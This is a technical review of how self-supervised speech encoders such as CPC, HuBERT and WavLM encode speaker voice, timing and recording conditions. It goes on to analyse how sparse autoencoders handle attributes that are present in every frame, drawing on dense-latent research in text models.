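In *Analyzing Speaker Information in Self-Supervised Models to Improve Zero-Resource Speech Processing*, van Niekerk, Nortje and colleagues (2021) showed that the mean of a recording's activations carries information about the speaker's voice. They used CPC-big, an encoder trained by contrastive predictive coding (CPC) to pick out the true continuation of a recording from a set of decoys. They averaged its frames over each utterance and assigned the utterance to whichever of 40 audiobook readers had the nearest average. This was right 95.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.8 per cent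 for averaged spectral features and 98.8 per cent for a network trained to recognise speakers.

In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) studied how the voice relates geometrically to the phones. They used the same encoder, a smaller CPC model and a third model that predicts upcoming frames directly. They averaged the frames from about eight minutes of speech for each of 40 speakers, and the frames labelled with each of 39 phones. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to each set of averages to get a set of speaker directions and a set of phone directions.

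In CPC-big the speaker and phone directions hardly overlapped. For each of the top 20 speaker directions, Liu and her co-authors measured the overlap with the closest phone direction on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (parallel). The average was 0.13 and the maximum 0.26. A random direction in a space of 512 dimensions would overlap by about 0.11 with the closest of 39 other random directions, so the speaker and phone directions are about as separate as unrelated directions would be.

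The separation was incomplete, however. When Liu and her co-authors averaged by speaker and phone together, ten of the 13 strongest directions matched only phone directions, one matched only a speaker direction, and two matched both. Those two separated male from female voices but also varied with the phone. Most of the strong directions thus distinguish phones, even though the data contained as many speakers as phones.

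They then removed the voice, either by subtracting the recording's mean or by deleting the speaker directions, and trained linear classifiers on single frames. Deletion replaces each frame *x* by *x* − (*x*ᵀ*v*)*v* for every speaker direction *v*. It does not require the recording's mean, so it can run while a person is still speaking. Guessing among 40 speakers gives an error of 97.5 per cent.

| Treatment of CPC-big activations | Speaker error | Phone error |
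|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45% | 25.18% |
| Subtract each speaker's mean | 76.07% | 25.19% |
| Subtract each utterance's mean | 69.04% | – |
| Delete 40 directions found on the same speakers | 82.30% | 25.37% |
| Delete 57 directions found on 251 other speakers | 65.52% | – |

The stable phone error shows that the voice can be removed without damaging the phones. The rise in speaker error is weaker evidence for the offset model than it appears, because subtracting each speaker's mean gives all speakers the same mean activation. When the means are equal, the best classifier that logistic regression can find ignores the activations, however else the voices differ. A linear classifier should therefore fail after this step even if the offset is only a small part of the voice.

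Van Niekerk and his co-authors used a nonlinear classifier, which is a fairer test. They subtracted each utterance's mean and rescaled each dimension to the same variance.

| Classifier on single frames | Speaker accuracy before | Speaker accuracy after | Phone accuracy before | Phone accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 93.4% | 14.8% | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| One hidden layer | 99.5% | 89.0% | 80.1% | 79.7% |

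Most of the information that distinguishes voices survived the subtraction. With one hidden layer of 1,024 units, the classifier still identified the correct speaker out of 40 from a single frame 89 per cent of the time, and the correct gender 98.1 per cent of the time.

Suppose, for example, that along some direction speaker A's [a] lies one unit above the average [a] and A's [s] lies one unit below the average [s], while speaker B's positions are reversed. If the two phones are equally common, both speakers have the same mean, so subtracting it leaves the differences between them in place. A classifier that uses both the phone and the position along this direction can still tell A from B. The offset model has no term for this interaction between voice and phone.

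### The same geometry in other models

In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the geometric comparison to HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0, two versions of WavLM and data2vec, another speech encoder. They deleted the speaker directions one at a time, strongest first, and recorded how much of the variance between phone averages was left. The area under the resulting curve, which is 1 if the deletions remove none of that variance, was high in all the trained models. In an untrained CPC network, the two strongest speaker directions were closely aligned with phone directions, so the separation in CPC-big comes from training. It is less clear that training produces the separation in HuBERT, because the last layers of an untrained copy also scored fairly high, though below the trained models.

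Phone classification also tended to be more accurate in layers with better separation, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 within the transformer models. Accuracy correlated more strongly with how evenly the phone averages spread over the available dimensions, at 0.69 to 0.90 across the trained models. These correlations don't show that separation causes the accuracy.

Liu and colleagues suggested that a model separates voice from phones because the two vary independently in speech. Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, tested this idea on tone languages, in which the pitch of a syllable distinguishes words. They compared wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese. In all of them, speaker and phone directions were largely orthogonal, and speaker and tone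 directions somewhat less so. Tone and phone directions were best separated for Mandarin speech, then Vietnamese, then Thai. Tones and phones are also most independent in Mandarin and least in Thai. This pattern fits the hypothesis, though with only three languages it is suggestive at most. The near-orthogonal directions that Choi and colleagues found for previous, current and next phones fit it too.

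Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, looked for a set of speaker directions in layer 11 of HuBERT that would also work for new speakers. They used LEACE, a method guaranteed to stop linear classifiers from identifying speakers in the data it is fitted to, and then tested it on 40 speakers who were not in that data. With the activations intact, a linear classifier identified these speakers on about 80 per cent of frames.

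| Speakers used to find the directions | Directions deleted | Speaker accuracy left | Phone error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 54.4% | 12.5% |
| 1,172 | 40 | 39.7% | 12.4% |
| 1,172 | 100 | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| 1,172 | 500 | 6.9% | 17.1% |

Without any deletion, the phone error was 12.2 per cent. Deleting 100 of the 768 dimensions of HuBERT's activations therefore removed most of the information about unfamiliar voices with almost no effect on phone recognition. Lowering speaker accuracy to 6.9 per cent required deleting 500 dimensions, at which point phone recognition began to get worse. A short list of "voice directions" will therefore not fully describe every voice. This is consistent with the offset model, which allows each recording's offset to be any vector.

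### Swapping one voice for another

Voice conversion, which makes one person's recording sound like another person, tests more directly whether a voice is an offset. If it is, adding the difference between two speakers' offsets to every frame should be enough to convert one voice to the other. Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) tried this in *LinearVC*, on layer 6 of WavLM-Large. They paired each frame of the source speaker with the most similar frame of the target speaker, fitted a transformation to the pairs, and turned the transformed frames back into sound.

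They judged the result with a speaker verifier, a program that decides whether two recordings come from the same person. Its equal error rate is its error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. A high rate is good here, and at 50 per cent the verifier cannot distinguish the converted speech from the target's real speech.

| Transformation | Equal error rate | Word error rate |
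|---|---|---|
| Constant shift only | 7.7% | 5.0% |
| Rotation and reflection | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Rotation and reflection plus shift | 28.3% | 5.0% |
| Any linear map | 31.8% | 5.4% |

A constant shift changed the voice considerably to the ear and left the words intelligible, but it did not arrive at the target voice. Rotating the activations came much closer. A rotation moves different frames by different amounts, which a shift cannot do. The numbers suggest replacing the offset model with

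$$x_{u,t} \approx S_u\, c_t + b_u ,$$

where *b*ᵤ is a constant vector, as before, and the matrix *S*ᵤ describes how speaker *u* alters the content. When speakers A and B say the same thing, their activations differ by (*S*_A − *S*_B)*c*ₜ + (*b*_A − *b*_B). Only the second part is an offset. The first changes with every phone, as in the example of [a] and [s].

Tanabu, Nishijima and colleagues (2026), in *SSL-GMMVC*, repeated the comparison with six other speakers. The verifier's equal error rate was less than 1 per cent for the shift and about 26 per cent for an unrestricted linear map. Listeners also found speech converted by the linear map more like the target, rating it 2.8 on a four-point similarity scale, against 1.6 for the shift (both with 200 training utterances). Tanabu and colleagues also fitted several linear maps per pair of speakers and converted each frame using the most suitable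 ones. With two maps, the choice partly followed the division between sonorants (vowels and sounds such as [m] or [l]) and obstruents (such as [s] or [t]). Using several maps raised the equal error rate only to about 27 per cent, so one linear map per pair of speakers does nearly as well.

Pairing frames may make the shift look worse than it is. The pairing selects target frames that already resemble the source, so the average difference within pairs is probably smaller than the true difference between the speakers' means. Neither study reports a shift by the difference between the means.

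*Eta-WavLM* (Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues, 2025) avoids pairing. It predicts the offset from a speaker embedding, a vector that a separate network computes for the whole utterance, and fits the prediction on nearly 1,000 hours of audiobooks. Subtracting the predicted offset from every frame of WavLM-Large lowered the accuracy of a classifier for ten speakers from 82.3 to 55.7 per cent. That is still well above the 10 per cent or so that guessing would give, although the paper calls the result speaker-independent. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from errors in the predicted offset, and the rest presumably comes from voice information that no constant vector holds.

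### Speaker information in silence

Feng, Hsu and Lee (2022), in *Silence is Sweeter Than Speech*, report that HuBERT stores speaker information mainly in silent frames. They divided recordings into ten equal parts and trained a speaker classifier that learned how much weight to give each. The last part, which had the most silence, always received the most weight. This held even when the parts were shuffled before being fed to HuBERT, so the weight depended on the part's content rather than its position.

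Natural pauses contain the sound of the room and the microphone, which could identify a recording without the voice. Feng and her co-authors therefore inserted artificial silence, a tenth as long as the recording, and trained classifiers on HuBERT's activations from one part at a time. When the silence was at the start, the classifier trained on it named the speaker correctly in 49.9 per cent of cases, compared with 33.7 to 41.6 per cent for the parts with speech. When it was at the end, the figures were 53.6 per cent and 35.4 to 43.3 per cent. The inserted silence contains no voice, so HuBERT's attention layers must have carried information about the speaker there from other parts of the recording.

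Under the offset model, a classifier would do better on silent frames even if the offset were the same in every frame, because silent frames have less changing content to obscure it. The accuracies therefore do not establish that the offset is larger in silence.

The results for the other parts are harder to reconcile with a uniform offset. When silence preceded the recording, accuracy on the first part with speech fell from 41.8 to 33.7 per cent, and when silence followed it, accuracy on the last part fell from 42.3 to 35.4 per cent. Parts farther from the silence generally lost less. Feng and her co-authors infer that silent frames draw speaker information away from speech. One could settle the matter by measuring the offset itself, averaging the difference between two speakers separately over pauses, over [a] and over [s], and comparing the direction and length of the resulting vectors.

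### Speaker identity in durations

People also differ in timing. In *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025) trained a speaker verifier whose only input is the sequence of phones in an utterance and the number of frames each one lasts. Its equal error rates (lower is better) on audiobook readers who were not in its training data were as follows.

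| Utterances per comparison | Average duration of each phone | Full sequence of durations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.9% | 24.2% |
| 4 | 32.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 | 26.0% | 1.8% |

When comparing two sets of eight utterances, the verifier identified readers almost without error from the phone lengths in order. Disguising the voice while preserving the timing raised the error rate only to 3.9 per cent. However, the sequence of phones also reveals the text, and each audiobook reader reads particular books, so the verifier may have partly recognised vocabulary or names. Average phone lengths are much less open to this objection, and their error rate of 26 per cent is still far better than guessing.

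A constant offset cannot represent how long a speaker's sounds last. If one speaker's [s] lasts seven frames and another's lasts five, the frames may be identical between the two speakers, and subtracting a constant from all of them does not change how many there are. An encoder with a few seconds of context could compute a summary, such as "fast speaker", and add it to every frame. That summary would be an offset, but the durations themselves would still exist only in the sequence of frames.

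### Noise, rooms and microphones

Much less is known about recording conditions than about voices. No study appears to have averaged a speech encoder's activations by room or microphone and compared the resulting directions with phone directions, as Liu and her co-authors did for speakers. Existing studies show that information about recording conditions is present, but provide little evidence about how the activations encode it.

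Background noise has received the most attention. In *Whisper-AT*, Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on the layers of speech recognisers to name 50 kinds of everyday sound. Whisper's deepest layers kept this information, while accuracy fell with depth in the other recognisers. A classifier using the last layer of the large Whisper model, averaged over time, identified 87 per cent of clips correctly. Gong and colleagues conclude that Whisper copes with noise by identifying it and taking it into account, not by discarding it. The clips contained no speech, so the experiment did not test whether the vector for rain, for example, stays constant while someone talks over it.

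A classifier on a weighted average of HuBERT's layers recognised 82 per cent of the sounds in tests by Gong and colleagues. *A Pre-training Framework that Encodes Noise Information for Speech Quality Assessment* (Sultana and Williamson, 2024) therefore seems to go too far in stating that most self-supervised speech models become invariant to background sounds.

*SEE* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to describing the geometry of noise. Zhang and colleagues played recordings of pure noise to language models that accept sound, and extracted noise directions from the activations. As the share of an activation's energy along these directions rose, performance fell, with correlations between −0.96 and −1.00. The noise directions are nearly orthogonal to those of clean requests, but only because Zhang and colleagues discarded every direction that wasn't. They also averaged each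 recording over time before looking for directions, which removed any variation within a recording.

The evidence on rooms is thinner still. *Probing Layer-Wise Robustness and Sensitivity of Speech Enhancement Models* (2025) examines speech enhancement networks, not encoders. Their early layers changed little when the researchers added reverberation, and in two of the networks later layers changed more. *SPADE* (2023) represents a room by one fixed vector per recording of about two seconds, but this is a design assumption. Meise and Haeb-Umbach (2026), in *Room Impulse Response Embeddings for Speech Enhancement in Noisy and Reverberant Environments*, also train a network specifically to represent rooms. They describe the robustness of self-supervised features to noise as an open challenge. Raj, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors*, found traces of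 the channel (the microphone and transmission line) in speaker embeddings. Those embeddings summarise a whole recording in one vector, so they cannot show how the channel affects single frames.

Physics gives some guidance on what enters the encoder. A fixed microphone adds a constant to the log spectrum, but steady noise does not, because noise adds to the sound before the logarithm. If speech has power *P* and noise has power *N*, the noise raises the level by

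$$10 \log_{10}\!\left(1 + \frac{N}{P}\right) \text{ decibels.}$$

Steady background noise raises the level of a vowel 20 decibels above it by 0.04 decibels. It raises the level of a faint consonant at the same level as the noise by 3 decibels, and in a pause it is the only sound. A constant hum therefore has most of its effect in the gaps. Reverberation also affects frames unevenly, because echoes can last several tenths of a second. Each frame contains remnants of earlier sounds, and the effect depends on what those sounds were.

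### What an offset can represent

For voices, the following table rests on measurements. For recording conditions it is largely an inference from the physics of the input.

| Attribute | Captured by a constant vector | Uneven across frames | Only in the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice quality | The average difference between speakers, enough to identify most of them | How a speaker alters each phone; possibly more speaker information in pauses | – |
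| Speaking rhythm | At most a summary such as "fast" | – | Phone durations and their order |
| Fixed microphone | Probably most of its effect | Whatever later layers make dependent on content | – |
| Steady background noise | An average level or type | Strong in pauses, weak under vowels | – |
| Room | Possibly a summary of the acoustics | Echoes that depend on the preceding sounds | The rate at which echoes fade |

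An encoder can change the form an attribute takes in the activations. HuBERT adds information about a voice to artificial silence, which contains no voice. An encoder could similarly spread a hum from the pauses into the vowels until it resembles an offset. Computing the offset separately for each phone and for pauses, at every layer, would show where this happens.

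## What a sparsity budget does to an attribute that is always present

The offset model leaves out part of what makes a voice recognisable, but it is simple enough to work out what SAE training does with a vector that is present in every frame. In *x* = μ + *o*ᵤ + *c*ᵤ,ₜ, the SAE's bias *b*_dec can take over the corpus mean μ but not one speaker's offset *o*ᵤ. The offsets average to zero over the corpus, so if no latent represents them and the bias moves away from μ by a vector δ, they contribute an average squared error of

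$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert o_u - \delta \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert o_u \rVert^2 + \lVert \delta \rVert^2 ,$$

which is smallest when δ is zero. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar point about an image model: once the average activation is gone, the SAE learns variation around it and not a shared offset. Whatever distinguishes one speaker from the average must therefore go into the latents or remain in the error.

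### Four possible outcomes

One possibility is dense coding, in which a few latents describe every voice by its position along shared directions. Suppose offsets vary along ten directions. A speaker can lie on either side of the average along each one, but a latent's strength is never negative, so each direction needs two latents that point opposite ways, only one of which is active at a time. The dictionary then has 20 such latents, each active on about half of the corpus, and every frame uses ten of them. With a budget of 50 active latents per frame, the voice uses a fifth of the budget. In a ten-second recording at 50 Hz, 5,000 of the 25,000 activations repeat the same ten numbers. With the budget of 13 that Wang and colleagues use for EnCodec, only three latents per frame would be left for everything else. Ten directions is a modest assumption, since Naowarat and colleagues had to delete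 100 from HuBERT to remove most of the information about unfamiliar voices.

An SAE could instead have one latent for each type of voice. With 20 equally common types, each latent is active on 5 per cent of the corpus, throughout the recordings that match it. The voice then takes one place per frame instead of ten. But a type is only a rough description of a speaker. If offsets are normally distributed and spread evenly over ten dimensions, information theory implies that *K* fixed vectors leave at least a share *K*^(−2/10) of the offsets' variance unexplained. For 20 vectors that is 55 per cent, and reducing it to 10 per cent would take at least 100,000 vectors. Latents can do somewhat better than fixed vectors because their strength can vary.

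Merging combines the voice with the content, so that one latent stands for "this vowel in a low voice". With 40 phones and 20 voice groups, this raises the number of latents from 40 to 800, which is 13 per cent of a dictionary of 6,144. It uses no more of the sparsity budget, because each frame uses one merged latent instead of one phone latent. If all the combinations are equally common, each merged latent is active in 0.125 per cent of frames. Aparin and colleagues' 500 million training frames would then contain 625,000 examples of each, which is enough to learn from. The groups distinguish only broad types of voice, but merged latents can also represent how a group pronounces a particular phone, which a constant offset cannot.

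The last possibility is omission: no latent represents the voice, and it stays in the error.

| Outcome | Latents in the dictionary | Extra places per frame | Density of each latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense coding, ten directions | 20 | 10 | about 50% |
| Voice types, 20 groups | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Merging, 40 phones × 20 groups | 800 instead of 40 | 0 | 0.125% |
| Omission | 0 | 0 | – |

A single SAE can combine these outcomes, for example by coding the difference between male and female voices densely and omitting finer differences.

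### How an offset drops out of the code

Omission is easiest to follow when all directions are at right angles. Suppose the dictionary contains every relevant direction with both signs, and write a frame as

$$x_t - b_{\text{dec}} = \sum_i a_i\, v_i + \sum_j c_{j,t}\, u_j ,$$

where the *a*ᵢ describe the voice and stay the same, while the *c*ⱼ,ₜ describe the content and change. Keeping a term of strength *a* lowers the squared error by *a*², so the best choice under TopK is to keep the *k* strongest terms. A voice term drops out of every frame in which at least *k* content terms are stronger.

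Suppose a typical frame has a squared length of 100, and the voice contributes 4 of that. The voice then has a length of 2, and spreading it evenly over ten orthogonal directions gives each term a strength of 2/√10 ≈ 0.63. If the 50th strongest content term has a strength of 1, TopK with a budget of 50 drops all ten voice terms. This lowers the explained variance by only 4 percentage points, which is easy to overlook. If the same voice lay along a single direction, its one term would have a strength of 2, and TopK would keep it.

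Averaging over a recording raises the voice's share from 4 per cent of a frame to 81 per cent of the average activation. The average of 100 independent phones has a hundredth of the squared length of a single phone, so the content shrinks from 96 to 0.96 while the voice stays at 4. The decoder is linear, so decoding the averaged latents gives the same result as averaging the decoded frames. Mean-pooled latents therefore lack most of the average activation, even though the SAE reconstructs each frame well.

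Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse the same situation for text. They model an activation as a stable cue along one direction, such as the word "wait" in a chain of reasoning, plus a component that varies over many directions. Even with a perfect dictionary, a sparse code keeps the cue and loses most of the varying component. Under an L1 penalty, the amount of that component recovered falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. For example, if the component is normally distributed and the cut-off is a fifth of its typical total length, the code retains 72 per cent of its squared length when it lies along one direction, 32 per cent when it is spread over ten and 1 per cent when it is spread over 100. Ma and colleagues offer the model as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of SAE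 training. For audio, it suggests that an SAE would keep a broad contrast such as male against female, which lies mostly along a few strong directions, more readily than the many small differences that identify a person.

A small error can also have a large effect on the model under study. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found in *Features that Make a Difference* that the effect of a disturbance on the predictions of GPT-2, a language model, could vary by three orders of magnitude depending on the disturbance's direction. They therefore changed TopK to choose latents by their estimated effect on the output as well as their strength. In a speech generator, this change might keep a weak voice term that strongly affects the sound, but nobody appears to have tried it.

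### L1, TopK and BatchTopK

The cut-off differs among the three sparsity rules. When the directions are orthogonal, an L1 penalty with constant λ removes every term weaker than λ/2 and reduces the others by λ/2. A constant voice term is therefore either kept in every frame or removed from every frame. If it is kept, it is too weak by λ/2 in every frame, so averaging over frames does not remove the error.

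Under TopK the cut-off changes with the content. In a pause, the 50th strongest content term might have a strength of 0.3, so voice terms of 0.63 enter the code. In a ten-second recording with two seconds of pauses, the voice latents would then be active on 100 of 500 frames. Mean pooling would reduce their strength to a fifth, while max pooling would leave it unchanged. A person who listened to the active frames might label these latents "silence". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes something similar in GPT-2. Its two densest latents follow the position in the text, which every token has, yet they are active on only about 40 and 35 per cent of tokens. The paper proposes that TopK suppresses their lower values.

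BatchTopK applies one cut-off to a whole batch. With 2,500 frames in a batch, the cut-off hardly changes between batches. After training, researchers usually replace it with a fixed threshold, as *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) explains. A constant term is then on or off throughout, as with L1 but without the shrinkage. In the example, a threshold of 0.6 keeps all ten voice terms and 0.7 drops them all, so a small change in the budget could determine whether the dictionary appears to represent voices. Real directions overlap, so a voice latent near the threshold would switch on and off as the content changed.

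The rules also differ in which form of coding they favour. Suppose a phone has a strength of 4 and a voice has a strength of 3 along a direction at right angles to it. Separate latents for the two have a total strength of 7, while a merged latent has a strength of √(4² + 3²) = 5, which cuts the L1 penalty by more than a quarter. Spreading the same voice evenly over ten latents raises its total strength from 3 to 9.5, and so raises the penalty. Under TopK and BatchTopK, each selected latent uses one place in the budget, whatever its strength.

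| Outcome | L1 | TopK | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense coding | Expensive, since the penalty adds up all ten strengths | Ten of *k* places in each frame where the terms make the cut | Ten places in every frame, taken from a shared budget |
| Voice types | One strength to pay for | One place | One place |
| Merging | Cheaper than separate latents | No extra place | No extra place |
| Omission | Terms weaker than λ/2 | Terms weaker than the *k*-th content term of that frame | Terms below a common threshold |

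All three rules therefore favour merging as long as the dictionary has room for it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show in simulations that a tight budget can also mix properties in another way. They generated activations from 50 known directions, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE with a budget of 5. Its latents blended properties that tended to occur together. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true directions under the same budget, so the wrong dictionary had the lower training loss. In a smaller simulation where the correct budget was 2, a budget of 1.8 caused blending even though training began from the correct solution.

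This blending follows correlations, and speakers and phones are nearly independent, so a phone latent is unlikely to include a particular voice. Background noise is more likely to be blended in, because it is strong in pauses and weak under vowels. With a tight budget, a latent for silence could easily include the hum of a common type of room.

### Dense latents in text models

The best evidence on dense coding comes from language models, where some SAE latents are active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) asked in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* whether such latents reflect something in the model or are a by-product of training. They counted a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Most of their analysis uses existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, but they also trained their own on that model and on GPT-2.

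Dense latents tended to come in pairs with opposite directions, as one would expect if each pair describes a single quantity that can lie above or below its average. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent *i* the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos\!\left(e_i, e_j\right)\cos\!\left(w_i, w_j\right),$$

where *e*ᵢ is the latent's encoder direction and *w*ᵢ its decoder direction. Two nearly opposite latents have cosines close to −1 in both the encoder and the decoder, so the product is close to 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score high, but the researchers found none. Most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9, and the same trend appeared in both models and with two different sparsity rules.

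To test where dense latents come from, researchers trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma, found the subspace spanned by its dense latents and set the activations to zero within it. They then trained a new SAE on what was left. If training produced dense latents regardless of its input, the new SAE should have had about as many. It had far fewer, while removing the subspace of an equally large set of ordinary latents had no such effect. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. It shows that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but not that each latent has a meaning of its own, because a few directions with large variance could produce dense latents whether or not the model used those directions.

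Sun and colleagues therefore looked for meanings, and sorted some of the dense latents into six kinds.

| Kind | What the latents follow | Layers of Gemma 2 2B (0 to 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, text throughout |
| Context-binding | The current topic, with different topics in different texts | Middle layers |
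| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words | Early layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Final layer |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | Studied in layer 25 |
| Principal component | The direction along which activations vary most | Layer 12, among others |

Nullspace latents made up 40 per cent of the dense latents in layer 25. Removing one pair of them changed how uncertain Gemma was about the next token, so at least that pair has a function. The share of dense latents was stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rose in the last two layers. The directions the dense latents spanned fell into three groups, one in layers 0 to 4, another in layers 10 to 22 and a third at the end.

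Context-binding latents are the closest parallel to a voice, because they stay active over long stretches of text. One pair switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed Gemma towards one member of a pair while it continued a text, and had another language model judge which member's examples the continuation resembled. The comparison was inconclusive in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. The latents seem to mark whichever topic is current rather than a particular topic. If an audio model had similar latents, one of them could mean "the person now speaking" and correspond to a different voice in each conversation, which comparing its strongest clips across recordings would not reveal.

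All of this concerns text, which has no microphone, room or voice. Sun and colleagues also explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse properties. Their results make dense coding of an always-present attribute plausible in audio but do not show that it happens.

### The dispute over dense latents

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* conjectures instead that opposite pairs in GPT-2 are "symptoms of optimization failure", in which the less dense latent cancels activations that the denser one should not have had. The less dense latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable. The experiment by Sun and colleagues is evidence against a pure training failure, but a failure that occurs only along certain directions would also disappear when those directions are removed.

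The number of dense latents depends on how researchers train the SAE. In a 2024 comparison, Anthropic counted latents active on more than 1 per cent of tokens. It found 261 with a TopK budget of 50 and 54 with a budget of 20, but only 13 in an L1-penalty SAE that averaged 38 active latents per token. With a budget of 100, dozens were active on more than 10 per cent of tokens and looked largely uninterpretable. Anthropic concluded that dense latents are harmful at high budgets but not at low ones. These counts are compatible with the experiment on Gemma. The activations may contain components that are nearly always present, with the sparsity rule determining whether dense latents represent them, as in the example of the ten voice terms.

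A year later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Joshua Batson offered plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest latents in a transcoder with 30 million latents, most of them related to tokens and grammar. They had expected such a large dictionary to split dense latents into sparser ones, and were surprised that any survived. This is some evidence against assuming that merging is always the outcome. They found no opposite pairs, but these may be specific to SAEs, since a transcoder predicts a layer's output instead of rebuilding its input.

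Other researchers have tried to prevent dense latents from forming. In a 2025 post from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a penalty on the number of active latents depends only on their mean density, so training has no reason to prefer many rare latents to a few dense ones. They added a term that grows with the square of a latent's density. For a latent of density *f*ᵢ, the penalty is then proportional to

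$$f_i \left(1 + \frac{f_i}{f_0}\right),$$

where *f*₀ is the density at which the new term becomes as large as the old one. The change removed most dense latents in Gemma 2 9B at a small cost in reconstruction. *Gemma Scope 2*, a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses a related penalty (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that it prevented high-frequency latents from forming.

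For a voice, such a penalty would move training from dense coding towards voice types or merging, even if the audio model itself represents voices along a few shared directions. With *f*₀ at 10 per cent, a latent active on half of all frames has a penalty of 0.5 × 6 = 3, while ten latents that divide the same frames equally have a total penalty of 10 × 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.75. Smith and colleagues themselves write that the penalty may only split each uninterpretable dense latent into several uninterpretable rarer ones. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a post about the same penalty, objected that dense latents might be the axes of a truly dense subspace, in which case splitting them would make the SAE less faithful.

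The objection is persuasive for audio because every recording has some value of loudness, pitch range and reverberation. A method that rules out dense latents in advance cannot show whether a model represents these properties densely. For MusicGen, Singh and colleagues discarded such latents only after training, which at least leaves the latents available for inspection.

### Whether constant attributes break sparsity

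The assumption that only a few properties are present at a time limits how many properties a frame has, however long they last, so a voice can be present in all 500 frames of a recording without violating it. A frame usually has one speaker, one microphone and one room, each out of many possibilities. The very deep voice in the earlier example, found in one utterance in twenty, is dense within its utterance, but only its sparsity across the corpus affects the loss.

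Sparsity fails when an attribute varies by degrees along many directions and nearly every speaker differs from the average along all of them, because no choice of zero point makes most of the values zero. Whether a voice is one category or many small measurements depends on the model under study, and the answer may differ between a speech recogniser and a voice generator.

How much of the sparsity budget an attribute uses depends on the mix of recordings as well as on the attribute itself. If a corpus contains studio and telephone recordings that differ by a constant vector, the bias can represent the more common type, and a single latent can add the difference for the other. When a share *p* of frames comes from telephone recordings, that latent takes min(*p*, 1 − *p*) places per frame on average.

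| Training corpus | Likely result for the constant difference |
|---|---|
| Studio only | In the bias, no latent |
| 5% telephone | One "telephone" latent with a density of 5% |
| 50% telephone | One latent with a density of 50%, for either type |
| 95% telephone | One "studio" latent with a density of 5% |

The direction is the same in the last three cases apart from its sign, yet a researcher who removes latents with a density above 25 per cent would discard it only in the balanced corpus. The number of speakers has a comparable effect. With 40 speakers, giving each speaker a latent takes 40 dictionary entries and one place per frame, which is fewer places than dense coding along ten directions needs. With 100,000 speakers, a dictionary of ordinary size can't hold a latent for each, so the SAE must use shared directions or coarse groups, or leave the voice in the error.

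### Signs that distinguish the outcomes

A researcher with a trained audio SAE can check which outcome has occurred by measuring latents before pooling.

| Outcome | Density | Duty cycle in a matching recording | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense coding | Up to about 50% | Near 100% | A partner with the opposite direction, never active at the same time |
| Voice types | The share of frames from such voices | Near 100% | Inactive throughout recordings of other voices |
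| Merging | Far below that of the phone | At most that of the phone | Responds to a phone in some voices and not in others |
| Omission | – | – | The average error over a recording identifies the speaker |

In the middle layers that Aparin and colleagues studied, almost no latents are active on more than half of the frames. This does not rule out dense coding, because each latent in an opposite pair would be active on about half of the frames or fewer. Searching for such pairs would be more informative than searching for latents that are always active.

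If the SAE omits an attribute that is always present, it leaves a constant error that averaging does not remove. Suppose the squared error per frame is 20, of which 4 comes from a missing offset. Averaged over 100 independent phones, the error falls to 4 + 16/100 = 4.16, whereas it would fall to 0.2 if it had no constant part. With an L1 penalty, some constant error remains even for a voice that the latents do represent, so one must also check whether the speaker can be identified from the latents. Training the same classifier on the original activations and on the SAE's reconstructions would show how much information the SAE loses. Smith and colleagues made this comparison for harmful requests to a chatbot and found that classifiers trained on the reconstructions did significantly worse on new types of request.

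The geometry of the dictionary provides a test for merging. If the voice is an offset, subtracting the direction for "[a] in a high voice" from the direction for "[a] in a low voice" should give roughly the same vector as the same subtraction for [i]. The match would be weaker if speakers pronounce individual phones differently.

The experiment on Gemma can easily be adapted to audio by subtracting each recording's mean activation from its frames and training a second SAE on the result. Latents for voice types and dense latents for the offset should disappear. Merged latents should partly survive, because voices still differ from phone to phone after the subtraction. Testing the first SAE on speakers who were not in its training data would further help distinguish latents for individual voices, which should stay mostly inactive, from shared directions, which should remain active.

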